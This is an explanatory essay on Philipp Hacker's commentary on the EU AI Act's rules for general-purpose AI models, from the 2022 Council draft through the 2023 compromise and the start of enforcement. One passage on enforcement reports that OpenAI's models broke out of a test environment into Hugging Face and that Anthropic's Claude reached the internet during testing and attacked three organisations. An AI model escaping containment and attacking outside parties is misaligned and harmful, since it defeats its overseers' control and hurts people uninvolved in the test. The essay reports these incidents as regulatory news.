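# Philipp Hacker on the EU AI Act's rules for foundation and general-purpose AI models

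## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and Hacker's part in the debate

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI systems with a particular use, such as software that sorts job applications. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which are large models, like those behind ChatGPT, that one company builds and many others use for their own purposes. The original proposal had no chapter on these models. Lawmakers worked out the rules between 2022 and 2024, and the duties on GPAI model providers have applied since 2 August 2025.

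Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, commented on these rules at each stage of their drafting. He has headed the Chair for Law and Ethics of the Digital Society at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder) since September 2020, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026). His background is in private law. His 2016 doctorate from Humboldt University of Berlin dealt with behavioural economics and the limits of disclosure as a legal tool, and his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, dealt with data in private law. His university page, the European New School of Digital Studies' *Chair for Law and Ethics of the Digital Society*, lists his research areas as emerging technologies, especially AI, contract law, data protection and intellectual property. He also advises the United Nations and German and EU institutions on AI regulation.

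### Hacker's texts on the model rules

Hacker's six main texts on the subject appeared within about a year, starting in January 2023. The earliest is a blog post of 20 January 2023, *Understanding and Regulating ChatGPT, and Other Large Generative AI Models*, which he wrote with Andreas Engel and Theresa List for Verfassungsblog, a German blog on public law. Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) followed with a longer academic paper, *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*. They put the first version online on 5 February and published the paper in the proceedings of a June conference in Chicago on fairness and accountability in computing. They revised the paper as the law changed, and the version of 12 May appeared one day after the European Parliament's committees voted on their own draft.

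Later that month the digital affairs committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, held a hearing on generative AI. Hacker answered the committee's eighteen questions in writing in his *Expert Testimony on Generative AI* (2023), dated 22 May, which quotes the paper at length.

Two more texts date from the days after the political deal of December 2023: the *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), in a version of 10 December, and *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023), a second post for Verfassungsblog. In January 2024 Hacker added a set of comments on the resulting legal text.

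### How the Act came to cover models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note on the final compromise. The proposal classified AI by how people use it. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter describe four classes in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024). The Act bans uses that carry an unacceptable risk, imposes the strictest duties on high-risk uses, requires transparency for limited-risk uses, and imposes no duties on the rest. It lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Gstrein and colleagues observe that general-purpose AI fits this scheme poorly because it has no specific purpose by which to classify it.

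France tried to close the gap in May 2022, when it held the presidency of the Council, the body in which the member states' governments negotiate EU laws. Its amendment added a category of "general-purpose AI systems" (GPAIS). The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022. Under that text, a GPAIS that might be used for a high-risk purpose had to meet, in principle, the duties for high-risk systems. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. By January 2023 the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and the GPAIS provision, which few people outside specialist circles had noticed, became one of the most contested in the Act.

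The European Parliament could take ChatGPT into account in its text, which its committees voted on on 11 May 2023 and the full chamber on 14 June. The text gave "foundation models" their own article, with duties for every provider of such a model, however others used it. Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated the wording of the law in what is called a trilogue. The treatment of general-purpose AI was among the hardest points, and France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the governments that resisted the Parliament's approach. The last session ran from 6 to 8 December 2023 and, after some 36 hours of bargaining, produced a compromise with two tiers of duties. According to a further note by the Council of the EU, officials brought the recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the articles, into line with the agreed articles in January 2024.

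Parliament formally approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council did so on 21 May. The Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August.

### The vocabulary

The drafts differ in terminology as well as in their rules. "Foundation model" comes from computer science. The Parliament defined it as an AI system "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The final Act instead uses "general-purpose AI model", which for most purposes means the same thing. Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, of the Stanford centre that studies such models, compared the versions in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* on the day the Act entered into force and found the definitions very similar.

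However, a model is a layer of infrastructure that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system that people can use as an application, as Mätzler and Jokic explain in *General-purpose AI models*. For example, GPT-4 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system built on it. The distinction determines which chapter of the Act applies.

The Act also distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system in a professional capacity, as a bank does when it uses one to process loan applications. The final Act's terms differ from those in Hacker's 2023 paper, where the "developer" is the company that builds the model and the "deployer" is whoever adapts the model to a specific use.

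The rules depend in two places on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The rules use two figures, 10^23 FLOP and 10^25 FLOP, the second of which is a hundred times the first.

### The rules now in force

Article 3(63) defines a GPAI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the provider puts the model on the market. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before their release, an exclusion that has since become important.

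Because companies cannot measure "significant generality", the Commission set a compute threshold in guidelines adopted on 18 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as a GPAI model if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, this is the compute typically used to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large dataset. The threshold is only indicative, so a model above it may exceptionally lack sufficient generality, and a model below it may have enough. The guidelines do not bind the courts, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively,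 but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them.

The rules apply to any company that places a GPAI model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A company from outside the EU must in general appoint a representative inside it. The Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly to include offering a model for download, providing access through a programming interface or a cloud service, and integrating it into an app. Purely internal use also counts if it is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU.

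Article 53 lays down the baseline duties, which fall on providers of all GPAI models. There are four:

- The provider keeps technical documentation of the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and hands it to the authorities on request.
- It gives companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act.
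- It has a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must identify and respect the reservations by which rights holders opt out of having their works mined for data.
- It publishes a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the Commission's department for these rules.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two obligations unless the model carries systemic risk. Bommasani and colleagues counted 25 requirements for GPAI models in the Act as a whole, most of them disclosures to authorities or downstream companies. Only the training summary is addressed to the public. For models without systemic risk, they found that only the copyright requirement obliges the provider to do something other than disclose information.

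Article 51 determines which models belong to the upper tier, that of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act's definition of systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. A model can enter this tier by two routes:

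- It has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once the cumulative compute for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP.
- The Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, because its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Providers can rebut the presumption. A provider whose model reaches the threshold, or will foreseeably reach it, must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue in the same notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop applying when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The research group Epoch estimated that eight models from seven developers were above the threshold in August 2024. The use of compute as a proxy for risk has been disputed since the December 2023 deal, and the Commission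 must amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary.

Under Article 55, the provider of a model classified this way must evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level from the model's development, placing on the market or use. It must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and it must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

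These duties are too general to specify how much testing is enough, so Article 56 provides for codes of practice that turn them into concrete measures. The AI Office was to have a code ready by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began to apply. Signing the code is voluntary. A provider that follows it can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a European technical standard replaces it, while a provider that does not follow it has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

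### The 2026 amendment and the start of enforcement

The EU has amended the Act once since adopting it, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The regulation moves the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. According to the regulation's recitals, the technical standards and national authorities for these systems were not ready in time.

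The Omnibus left the rules for general-purpose models almost unchanged. It neither suspends nor defers them, the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The Commission's online edition of the Act flags passages that the Omnibus changed, and it flags nothing in *Article 51* or *Article 53*. The AI Office did gain wider supervisory powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The chapter on general-purpose models, which lawmakers added late, already applies, while the duties for high-risk uses, around which the Commission built its 2021 proposal, do not yet apply.

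The rules for general-purpose models apply in steps. Providers had to comply from 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine them, and the AI Office promised to treat signatories of the code who fell short as acting in good faith. Providers of models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

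The first case came within months, after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic also reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report an EU inquiry, on 14 October. That month the Commission sent both companies requests for information, asking among other things whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open before the end of the month or slip to January. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), however, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that it had so far "only sent requests for information"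 and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings against either company.

It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disputed this as soon as the inquiry became known, and the difficulty is the exclusion for research and development before release, since both companies' models escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 lends that reading some support, because the risks a provider must assess include those that stem from development. But Article 55 binds only providers of GPAI models, and the definition in Article 3(63) excludes models that exist solely for research before their release. Much may therefore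 depend on whether the escaped models were already on the market in some form.

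## January to May 2023: the Council draft, the Parliament's amendments and Hacker's three layers

Hacker's criticism began with the three articles on general-purpose AI systems (GPAIS) in the Council's text of December 2022. Under Articles 4a and 4b, the high-risk duties applied to any GPAIS that could be put to a high-risk use, even if nobody ever used it that way. The most demanding duty was to run a risk management system, a continuing process for finding and reducing risks. Article 4c exempted providers from these duties if they excluded all high-risk uses in good faith.

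### The argument against the Council draft

Hacker, Engel and List argued against these articles in their January post on Verfassungsblog, and Hacker and colleagues expanded the argument in the April version of their paper. In their view, large models have so many uses that at least one will practically always be high-risk. A language model can rank job applicants or draft letters to hospital patients, and an image model might illustrate the safety features of a regulated product. Article 4b would therefore cover virtually every large generative model.

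They think Article 4c would not help the provider either. A company that releases such a model must know that some customer will probably use it for a high-risk purpose, so it cannot exclude all such purposes in good faith unless it can verifiably block them by technical means. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) treats the same article as a loophole that would let developers avoid responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. The two disagree about how strictly authorities would have applied the good-faith condition. Hacker takes the condition seriously, but the institute had reason to worry, since an authority might have found it hard to show what a provider knew. The question never came up in practice because lawmakers dropped the article.

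Without the exception, the provider has to identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from every high-risk use in the Act's annexes, devise measures against them, and test the model's performance, robustness and cybersecurity for each use. The January post calls this a task that "borders on the impossible". Many of the right measures depend on how a customer sets up the model, which the provider does not yet know, and many of the uses will never occur because they are unprofitable. A more versatile model has more uses to assess, so providers of the most capable models would be the least able to comply.

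This step somewhat overstates the duty. The draft passage that Hacker and colleagues quote covers "known and foreseeable risks most likely to occur", so a provider could have argued that it excluded unlikely uses. The duty would still have covered hiring, lending, insurance, education and medicine, all likely uses of ChatGPT.

Finally, the draft imposed the same duties on all providers, including open-source developers. The Act's research exemption would arguably have stopped covering Stable Diffusion, an image generator that came out of a research project at LMU Munich, once its developers released it to the public. Hacker and colleagues expected that only companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, with its partner OpenAI, could afford to comply. They pointed to similar effects of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Providers would also have faced lawsuits, because the AI liability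 rules then under discussion made it easier to claim damages from a company that had breached the Act. If providers kept their models out of the EU instead, companies there would have to build on weaker and possibly less safe ones.

Others shared the concern about competition. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, warns that applying every duty to every provider would consolidate the lead of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hacker told a Bundestag committee on 24 May that some compliance costs are fixed, according to the minutes of the hearing (*Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung*, 2023). He said Google and Microsoft could bear these costs easily but smaller European firms could not, which might result in a duopoly. He also said that Google offered its chatbot Bard in 180 countries but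 not in the EU.

Hacker proposed attaching the duties to specific uses of a model instead. In January, he, Engel and List compared this to the rules for screws: if every screw had to be fit for combat aircraft, nobody could afford the ones that hold IKEA furniture together. Under this approach, a company that screens CVs with a language model would have to meet the high-risk duties for that use, but the model's developer would not have to meet them for every possible use.

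The comparison with aircraft screws is imperfect because an aircraft manufacturer can order screws made to the aerospace standard and inspect them, while a company that screens CVs with GPT-4 gets the same model as everyone else and cannot see how OpenAI trained it. Hacker and colleagues noted that many of the duties for high-risk systems concern training data and design, and that a small company at the end of the chain has neither the information nor the expertise to fulfil them. They therefore wanted the law to compel developers to cooperate.

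### The birthday invitation

The birthday example was a response to a different plan. On 7 February 2023 it emerged that the European Parliament intended to put generative AI in general on the Act's high-risk list, except where a human had reviewed the output and a person or organisation was legally responsible for it.

Hacker and colleagues imagine two busy parents who use ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion to design the invitation to their five-year-old daughter's birthday, then send it after only a glance. Both systems count as high-risk because nobody has properly reviewed the invitation, even though the worst outcome is that the parents embarrass their daughter. Article 6(3) of the Council's text exempted a listed system from the duties if its output was "purely accessory" to an action or decision, but this exemption would not apply because AI produced the whole invitation.

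The exception for reviewed output would also have covered malicious uses. If an authoritarian government's troll army had someone approve each item of a hate campaign, the system that generated it would no longer have counted as high-risk. Besides, the duties fell mainly on developers and deployers, but the user decided whether to review the output, so a cautious developer would have had to assume that nobody did.

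The example is a good argument against listing a whole technology as high-risk, but a weaker one for relieving developers of duties, because the parents and the troll army may be using the same model.

### Article 28b

The article on foundation models that the Parliament's committees adopted in May, Article 28b, took another route. It required providers to do the following, among other things:

- assess and reduce the risks they could reasonably foresee to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and to the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with the help of independent experts;
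- apply data governance measures to the training data, particularly against bias;
- maintain appropriate levels of performance, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life.

Another paragraph, which Hacker calls the "ChatGPT Rule", applied to generative models. Their providers had to tell users that they were dealing with AI, take precautions against output that breaches EU law, and disclose the copyrighted material in their training data.

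Hacker had mixed views of the draft. On 19 May, he, Engel and Amelie Berz published a comment on the news site TechMonitor titled "The EU AI Act is improving – but still contains fundamental flaws". In his testimony three days later, Hacker preferred the Parliament's definition of a foundation model to the Council's definition of a GPAIS, which he considered so vague that lawmakers should abandon the term. The April paper had called for a definition that required "significant generality of ability, task, or output", and the final Act also uses "significant generality" as its test. He also welcomed the data governance rules, which matched his own proposals.

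His main objection was that the risk assessment still concerned the model itself, so providers would again have to deal with risks that might never materialise. He called this "tantamount to classifying foundation models as high-risk per se". The KI Bundesverband (2023), the German AI industry association, similarly complained that the Parliament was placing foundation models under general suspicion of being high-risk applications.

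Formally, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted, the committees' text did not class foundation models as high-risk unless a provider integrated them directly into a high-risk system. Article 28b also left out some of the duties for high-risk systems, such as human oversight. Hacker's claim is therefore too broad as a description of the article, but it is fair for risk management, the duty he worried about most, because Article 28b required it before anyone had chosen a use for the model.

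Speakers at the Bundestag hearing disagreed about whether a provider can do this sensibly. Hacker said that nobody could foresee which of a million possible uses would actually happen, so it made little sense to go through them all at the start. Jonas Andrulis, head of the German model developer Aleph Alpha, agreed that his company could neither predict nor control what its customers did. Gerhard Schabhüser, vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency, also sided with Hacker and wanted a few rules to apply to models and most to apply to applications.

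Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI, disagreed. She said that OpenAI itself had described the risks of GPT-4 quite well, and that the consequences for the high-risk areas were not hard to work out. For example, a model that makes things up is unsuitable for medical diagnosis, and a biased one for recruitment. Her examples show that a developer can assess a model's general failings without a list of its uses, but not that the developer can decide how much error a particular hospital or employer should tolerate, which Hacker wanted decided for each application.

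Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam likewise thought it impossible to predict all the risks, and concluded that providers must keep monitoring them after release. A single assessment before release would miss many of the risks that concerned her, as would a rule that left everything to individual deployers.

Hacker supported disclosure of copyrighted training material but worried about the cost of identifying it precisely. Even experts often disagree about whether copyright protects a given work. He argued that a developer that had trained a model on 20 million images should not have to investigate the legal status of each one. It should be enough to disclose all the works that might be protected, including doubtful cases, and let authors who found their work listed decide whether to assert a right. This would have reduced developers' costs but given authors longer lists to search.

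He was harsher about a separate duty in Article 29a to assess the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights. He considered these rights too vague to translate into technical requirements. They also primarily bind the state, and apply to private companies only in exceptional cases.

### The three layers

The April version of the paper set out its proposal under the heading "Focus on Deployers and Users". A deployer is a company that adapts a model to a specific use. The proposal would have given developers certain duties on non-discrimination and training data, but left risk management and the performance and robustness thresholds mainly to deployers and users. The version Hacker quoted in May divides the duties into three layers, which the April version did not, and defines the developers' share more clearly.

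The first layer consists of minimum standards for all models. Existing EU law on data protection, discrimination and product liability applies in any case. Hacker adds five sets of duties for developers:

- **Transparency:** they report where the training data came from and how they selected it, how well the model performs, what incidents of harmful content occurred and what they did about them. Where technically feasible, they also disclose the model's greenhouse gas emissions.
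- **Data governance:** they follow selected rules on training data, above all to reduce bias.
- **Cybersecurity:** they meet the Act's requirements on protection against attack.
- **Sustainability:** they compare the climate footprint of different types of model during development and, where two perform about equally well, choose the cleaner one.
- **Content moderation:** they set up procedures for dealing with harmful output, modelled on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

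Risk management belongs to the second layer rather than to this list. The second layer is the full set of high-risk duties, which applies only when someone actually uses a model for a high-risk purpose.

The third layer requires companies along the value chain to cooperate so that each can get the information it needs to comply. The Council's draft already required providers to cooperate with users, but Hacker and colleagues thought the provision was too vague because a developer could refuse by citing trade secrets. They borrowed a solution from pre-trial discovery in the United States, where parties to a lawsuit must hand over evidence. A court could order disclosure under conditions, exempt certain secrets, or appoint a neutral expert to decide what the other side may see. Developers could also require their customers to sign confidentiality and non-compete agreements.

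The proposed liability rule is based on the GDPR's rule for companies that jointly control personal data. The companies would agree in writing who fulfils which duty and publish the core of the agreement, but an injured person could claim full compensation from any of them. A developer's or deployer's liability would end where its influence over the model ends. This layer is the most elaborate part of the plan. The second layer depends on it, because if a developer can delay disclosure through litigation, the company that screens CVs remains responsible for a model it cannot examine.

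### Notice and action for a chatbot

The DSA requires platforms such as Facebook to let users report content as illegal. The platform must then review the content and remove it if it is illegal. This procedure is called notice and action. Online platforms must give priority to reports from trusted flaggers, who have registered as such with a member state.

Hacker and colleagues argue that these rules do not cover a chatbot offered on its own. The DSA applies to intermediaries, and the closest category is hosting services, which store information that a user provides. A chatbot's user provides only a prompt, and the model produces the text. The DSA does apply once someone posts that text on a social network, but by then it may be too late to stop it from spreading. Most of the platform rules do not apply to closed groups on WhatsApp and Telegram.

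Hacker therefore wanted to extend the procedure to the point where the model generates the content. Any user could report problematic output. Trusted flaggers, who might be technically skilled NGOs or volunteer programmers, would look for it by trying out prompts and searching the internet for ways around the chatbot's safeguards. They would send the prompt and the output to a contact point at the company, which would forward both to the developer's or deployer's engineers. The engineers would have to respond, starting with the trusted flaggers' reports. They would change the model or block its output so that the prompt no longer worked, and then look for easy workarounds. Models with very many users would also need comprehensive audits.

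The procedure would work less well for chatbots than for platforms. People who generate a hate campaign will not report it, and usually nobody else sees the output before they publish it, so the procedure would depend heavily on the trusted flaggers. A platform can also delete a post, whereas a chatbot may produce much the same text again from a slightly different prompt.

Hacker expected companies to build generative models into search engines and social networks, where the DSA would technically apply, though he thought it would need updating. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), a paper on how chatbots moderate election content, cites two examples of the Commission since using the DSA in such cases. The Commission compelled Microsoft to provide information on generative AI risks in its search engine Bing, and it sent requests on the same subject to six very large platforms and two very large search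 engines. The DSA already covered these services, so the examples do not settle whether it also covers stand-alone chatbots.

### Wachter's reply

Sandra Wachter, professor of technology and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, answered Hacker's argument most directly. A footnote in the April paper thanks her for pressing Hacker on whether developers can present themselves as mere intermediaries.

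At the Bundestag hearing she argued that a technology can be risky in itself, wherever people use it. She said foundation models always raise problems of bias, data protection and explainability, and people can always use them for misinformation. She compared them to clay, whose supplier must make sure it is not toxic. The potter is responsible for what he makes of it, and the buyer of a vase can put flowers in it or throw it at someone's head. She argued that all three should be liable.

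She went further at a press briefing with Hacker on 7 December 2023, which Science Media Center Germany's *AI Act* (2023) transcribes. She said that a model with so many uses that nobody can foresee the risks is by definition a high-risk technology. She added that if a mountain spring were contaminated with lead, it would make little sense to force every household to install a filter if nobody cleaned up the spring. She did not name Hacker as her opponent, and by then he agreed that it was better to correct an error at the root than a thousand times in the applications.

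Some flaws in a foundation model carry over to every product built on it. *Protect the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, gives the example of biased training data, which makes discriminatory output more likely whatever product developers do. Hacker had accepted this point by May, when he placed data governance and cybersecurity in his first layer. Other risks arise only in use. A model that invents facts does little harm when it writes a birthday invitation but a great deal when it makes a diagnosis, and a hospital would still have to judge how far to trust the model even after its developer had improved it.

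Wachter's argument from definition is less convincing. If nobody can foresee how people will use a model, that is a reason to test and monitor it, but not proof that the risk is high. Her reply does expose a gap in the three layers, however. Writing malware is not among the purposes on the Act's list, such as hiring or lending, so the second layer does not apply when someone uses a model for it, and there may be no deployer to take precautions. The developer is then the only company that can prevent the harm, and under the May proposal its main duty in such a case is content moderation.

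Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models also drew on Hacker's proposal in its own plan for the Act, published on 1 December 2023, a week before the political deal. France, Germany and Italy were then calling for "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models. The centre cited the three-layer proposal, alongside the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as academic support for binding requirements. The proposal's first layer does support them, although Hacker had told the Bundestag that rules for models should be the exception. The centre's plan had two tiers. It set disclosure duties for models in general and required risk management policies, red teaming and external audits for those with a high impact on society.

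## The December 2023 compromise: two tiers and a compute threshold

On 18 November 2023, less than three weeks before the last trilogue session, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing legal duties for foundation models. The negotiators had been discussing a graduated approach, with stricter rules in the Act for models with a greater impact. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that such a compromise looked less likely after this U-turn.

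Italy, France and Germany's paper *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) argues that the risks lie in the application of AI systems "rather than in the technology itself". It opposes untested legal norms for foundation models and any division of them into two tiers, and proposes "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. The mandatory part is a model card, in which the developer describes a model's size, intended use and limits, and the results of bias studies and red teaming. An AI governance body could check the cards, and companies could report developers who broke the code. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them after an impact assessment if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches.

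The three governments wanted European developers to be able to compete. An earlier plan would have bound only the largest providers, most of them American. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, the governments feared that customers would trust smaller European providers less under that plan. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said that Europe had to "regulate the applications and not the technology" to be among the leaders in AI.

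The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband, 2023) supported them on both points. It wanted the Act to focus on high-risk applications, and it considered tiers based on FLOP impractical and inflexible. But many of its more than 400 members build on other companies' models, and on their behalf it asked for a clear list of minimum duties. It argued that without proper documentation, these members would face a liability risk they could not manage. They might then turn to the developers rich enough to promise to cover their customers' legal costs.

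### Hacker's answer

At the 7 December briefing transcribed by Science Media Center Germany, Hacker told journalists that he had opposed self-regulation from the start. He argued that nobody can hold a company to a voluntary code once it loses interest, and gave the example of Twitter, which left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation after Elon Musk bought the company.

The comparison is a little unfair, since the three governments would have required every developer to publish a model card. But a developer that published a poor card, or none, would have faced no penalty for an unspecified period. At the same briefing, Wachter called this *lex imperfecta*, the legal term for a rule that nobody can enforce. The Act's own code of practice is also voluntary, but a provider that leaves it is still bound by the Act.

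The other half of Hacker's answer was about cost. In the economic analysis of law, the duty to prevent a harm should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose a thousand companies have built products on a language model with a security flaw that its developer could repair for €1 million. If each company spends €10,000 on a workaround instead, they spend €10 million in total, and some of the workarounds will fail. In his post of 13 December, Hacker called this a "very economically liberal" argument, so it should have appealed to governments worried about the burden on business.

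The least-cost avoider principle supports giving developers the duties for flaws that are the same in every product that uses their model, and deployers the duties for risks that depend on the use, such as a hospital's reliance on a model's diagnoses. It does not by itself settle how many of the duties belong with the developer.

Hacker also thought that France and Germany had misjudged their own interests. Each had only a few model developers, such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Most European AI companies built on other companies' models or used different kinds of AI, for example to detect cancer. Self-regulation would have shifted the burden to the companies that built on the models. The German AI Association's worries about liability support this argument, although the association sided with the governments. Hacker suspected that the paper was mainly meant as a signal to venture capital investors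 that Europe wanted AI. He sympathised with that aim but would have pursued it with subsidies and safe harbours, which are technical specifications that protect any company that follows them.

### The 1% estimate

Some objected that binding rules deter innovation. Hacker replied that compliance for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would add about 1% to development costs, which even Mistral and Aleph Alpha could and should pay. The figure comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), published just before the deal by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. The Future Society used it to recommend stricter rules than those under negotiation.

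The study prices the Parliament's Article 28b, the strictest text on the table. For a model of 10^24 FLOP it adds up three items:

- €362,500 for internal evaluation, by five extra employees over three months at San Francisco salaries;
- about €101,000 for evaluation by outside experts, with a 10% chance that the model fails and needs a second round;
- €360,000 for technical documentation and quality management, which the study takes from the Commission's 2021 estimates for high-risk systems.

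The total of about €824,000 is 1.34% of an investment of €61 million. For GPT-4, with an investment of €457 million, the share is 0.22%.

The Future Society acknowledges that these are "back-of-the-envelope calculations". The salaries are two to three times the European level, so they probably overstate the cost. Other assumptions make the percentage look smaller. The investment includes buying all the chips, although a small company might rent them for much less. It also includes €41 million a year for staff, half of what OpenAI spent on its employees in 2022. If the team cost €5 million instead, the share would be about 3.4%. The study leaves out data governance and the summary of copyrighted training data, and counts the cost of finding problems but not of fixing them.

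Even a few per cent would be a modest price for a safer model, so Hacker's conclusion is reasonable for models of 10^24 FLOP and above. His case for requiring all providers to do red teaming is weaker, because much of the cost is fixed and takes up a larger share of a smaller model's budget. By the study's method, the chips and energy for a model of 10^23 FLOP cost about €1.9 million. With the same €5 million team, the full set of duties would make up about a tenth of the total, though red teaming alone would cost less.

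At a second briefing in January 2024, transcribed in Science Media Center's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024), Hacker said that compliance costs were no problem for large companies, or typically for start-ups that develop top models. He said they were a considerable hurdle for small and medium-sized companies, especially those with high-risk systems. Björn Ommer, a computer scientist at LMU Munich, thought it too early to tell whether the Act would shield large companies from competition. He said they could afford to comply, while smaller ones might find the remaining legal uncertainty too risky.

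### A toothless baseline

Despite the three governments' opposition, the deal imposed binding duties on every provider and added a second tier for models with systemic risk. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains that this structure follows the DSA, which has general duties for all platforms and heavier duties for very large ones. The duties in each tier were largely those now in Articles 53 and 55.

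Hacker welcomed the deal but called the baseline duties "a tiger too toothless", because they amounted to little more than transparency and copyright. In his statement of 10 December, Hacker found four things missing:

- Cybersecurity for all models. A weakness in a model passes to the applications built on it and may give criminals or hostile states a back door into them.
- Content moderation. Providers should have a system for preventing output that is illegal in any member state where the model is available, and for handling requests for medical or psychological advice. He also repeated his proposal to extend the DSA's reporting procedure to generative AI.
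- Red teaming for all models. Even smaller ones might help people to write malware or to plan attacks with biological or chemical weapons.
- Access for vetted researchers. The DSA already gives approved researchers access to data from very large platforms, and Hacker wanted a similar right for models so that outsiders could verify the companies' own safety tests.

Wachter agreed about researchers and said red teaming would not be enough, because testing a model through its public interface is like questioning the doorman of a house instead of going inside to look. Hacker also wanted researchers to have access to the model itself, but warned that someone might use this access to copy it.

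Content moderation would be the hardest of the four to put into law. Member states define illegal speech differently, and whether a sentence is illegal often depends on who publishes it and where. A provider would have to filter for 27 legal systems or apply the strictest rule everywhere. Cybersecurity is the easiest to justify, since the provider is clearly the least-cost avoider.

Hacker was less critical in January. He called the minimum rules fairly proportionate and listed them first among his reasons for preferring the Act to no Act. He was also pleased that the text had settled one of his worries from May by letting providers summarise their datasets instead of having to check the copyright status of every item.

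### The change since May

Hacker found the upper tier's duties "fairly comprehensive and good", and asked only that outsiders take part in the red teaming to keep the assessment unbiased. His position had changed since May, when he wrote in his testimony that developers were "arguably not well-placed" to analyse systemic risks and suggested that the AI Office, national regulators or NGOs might do it. By December he wanted the providers of GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, as well as GPT-4, to manage these risks.

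Hacker had supported binding minimum standards, including cybersecurity and content moderation, since May. He also still believed that the full high-risk duties should depend on a model's use.

The two positions are partly compatible. In May he objected to a duty to work through every possible high-risk use in advance. The December duties concern risks that come from a model's capabilities, and a developer can test whether a model helps people write malware without knowing who its customers are. Even in May, he wanted providers of sufficiently large models to set up a "more comprehensive compliance system" along the lines of Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks.

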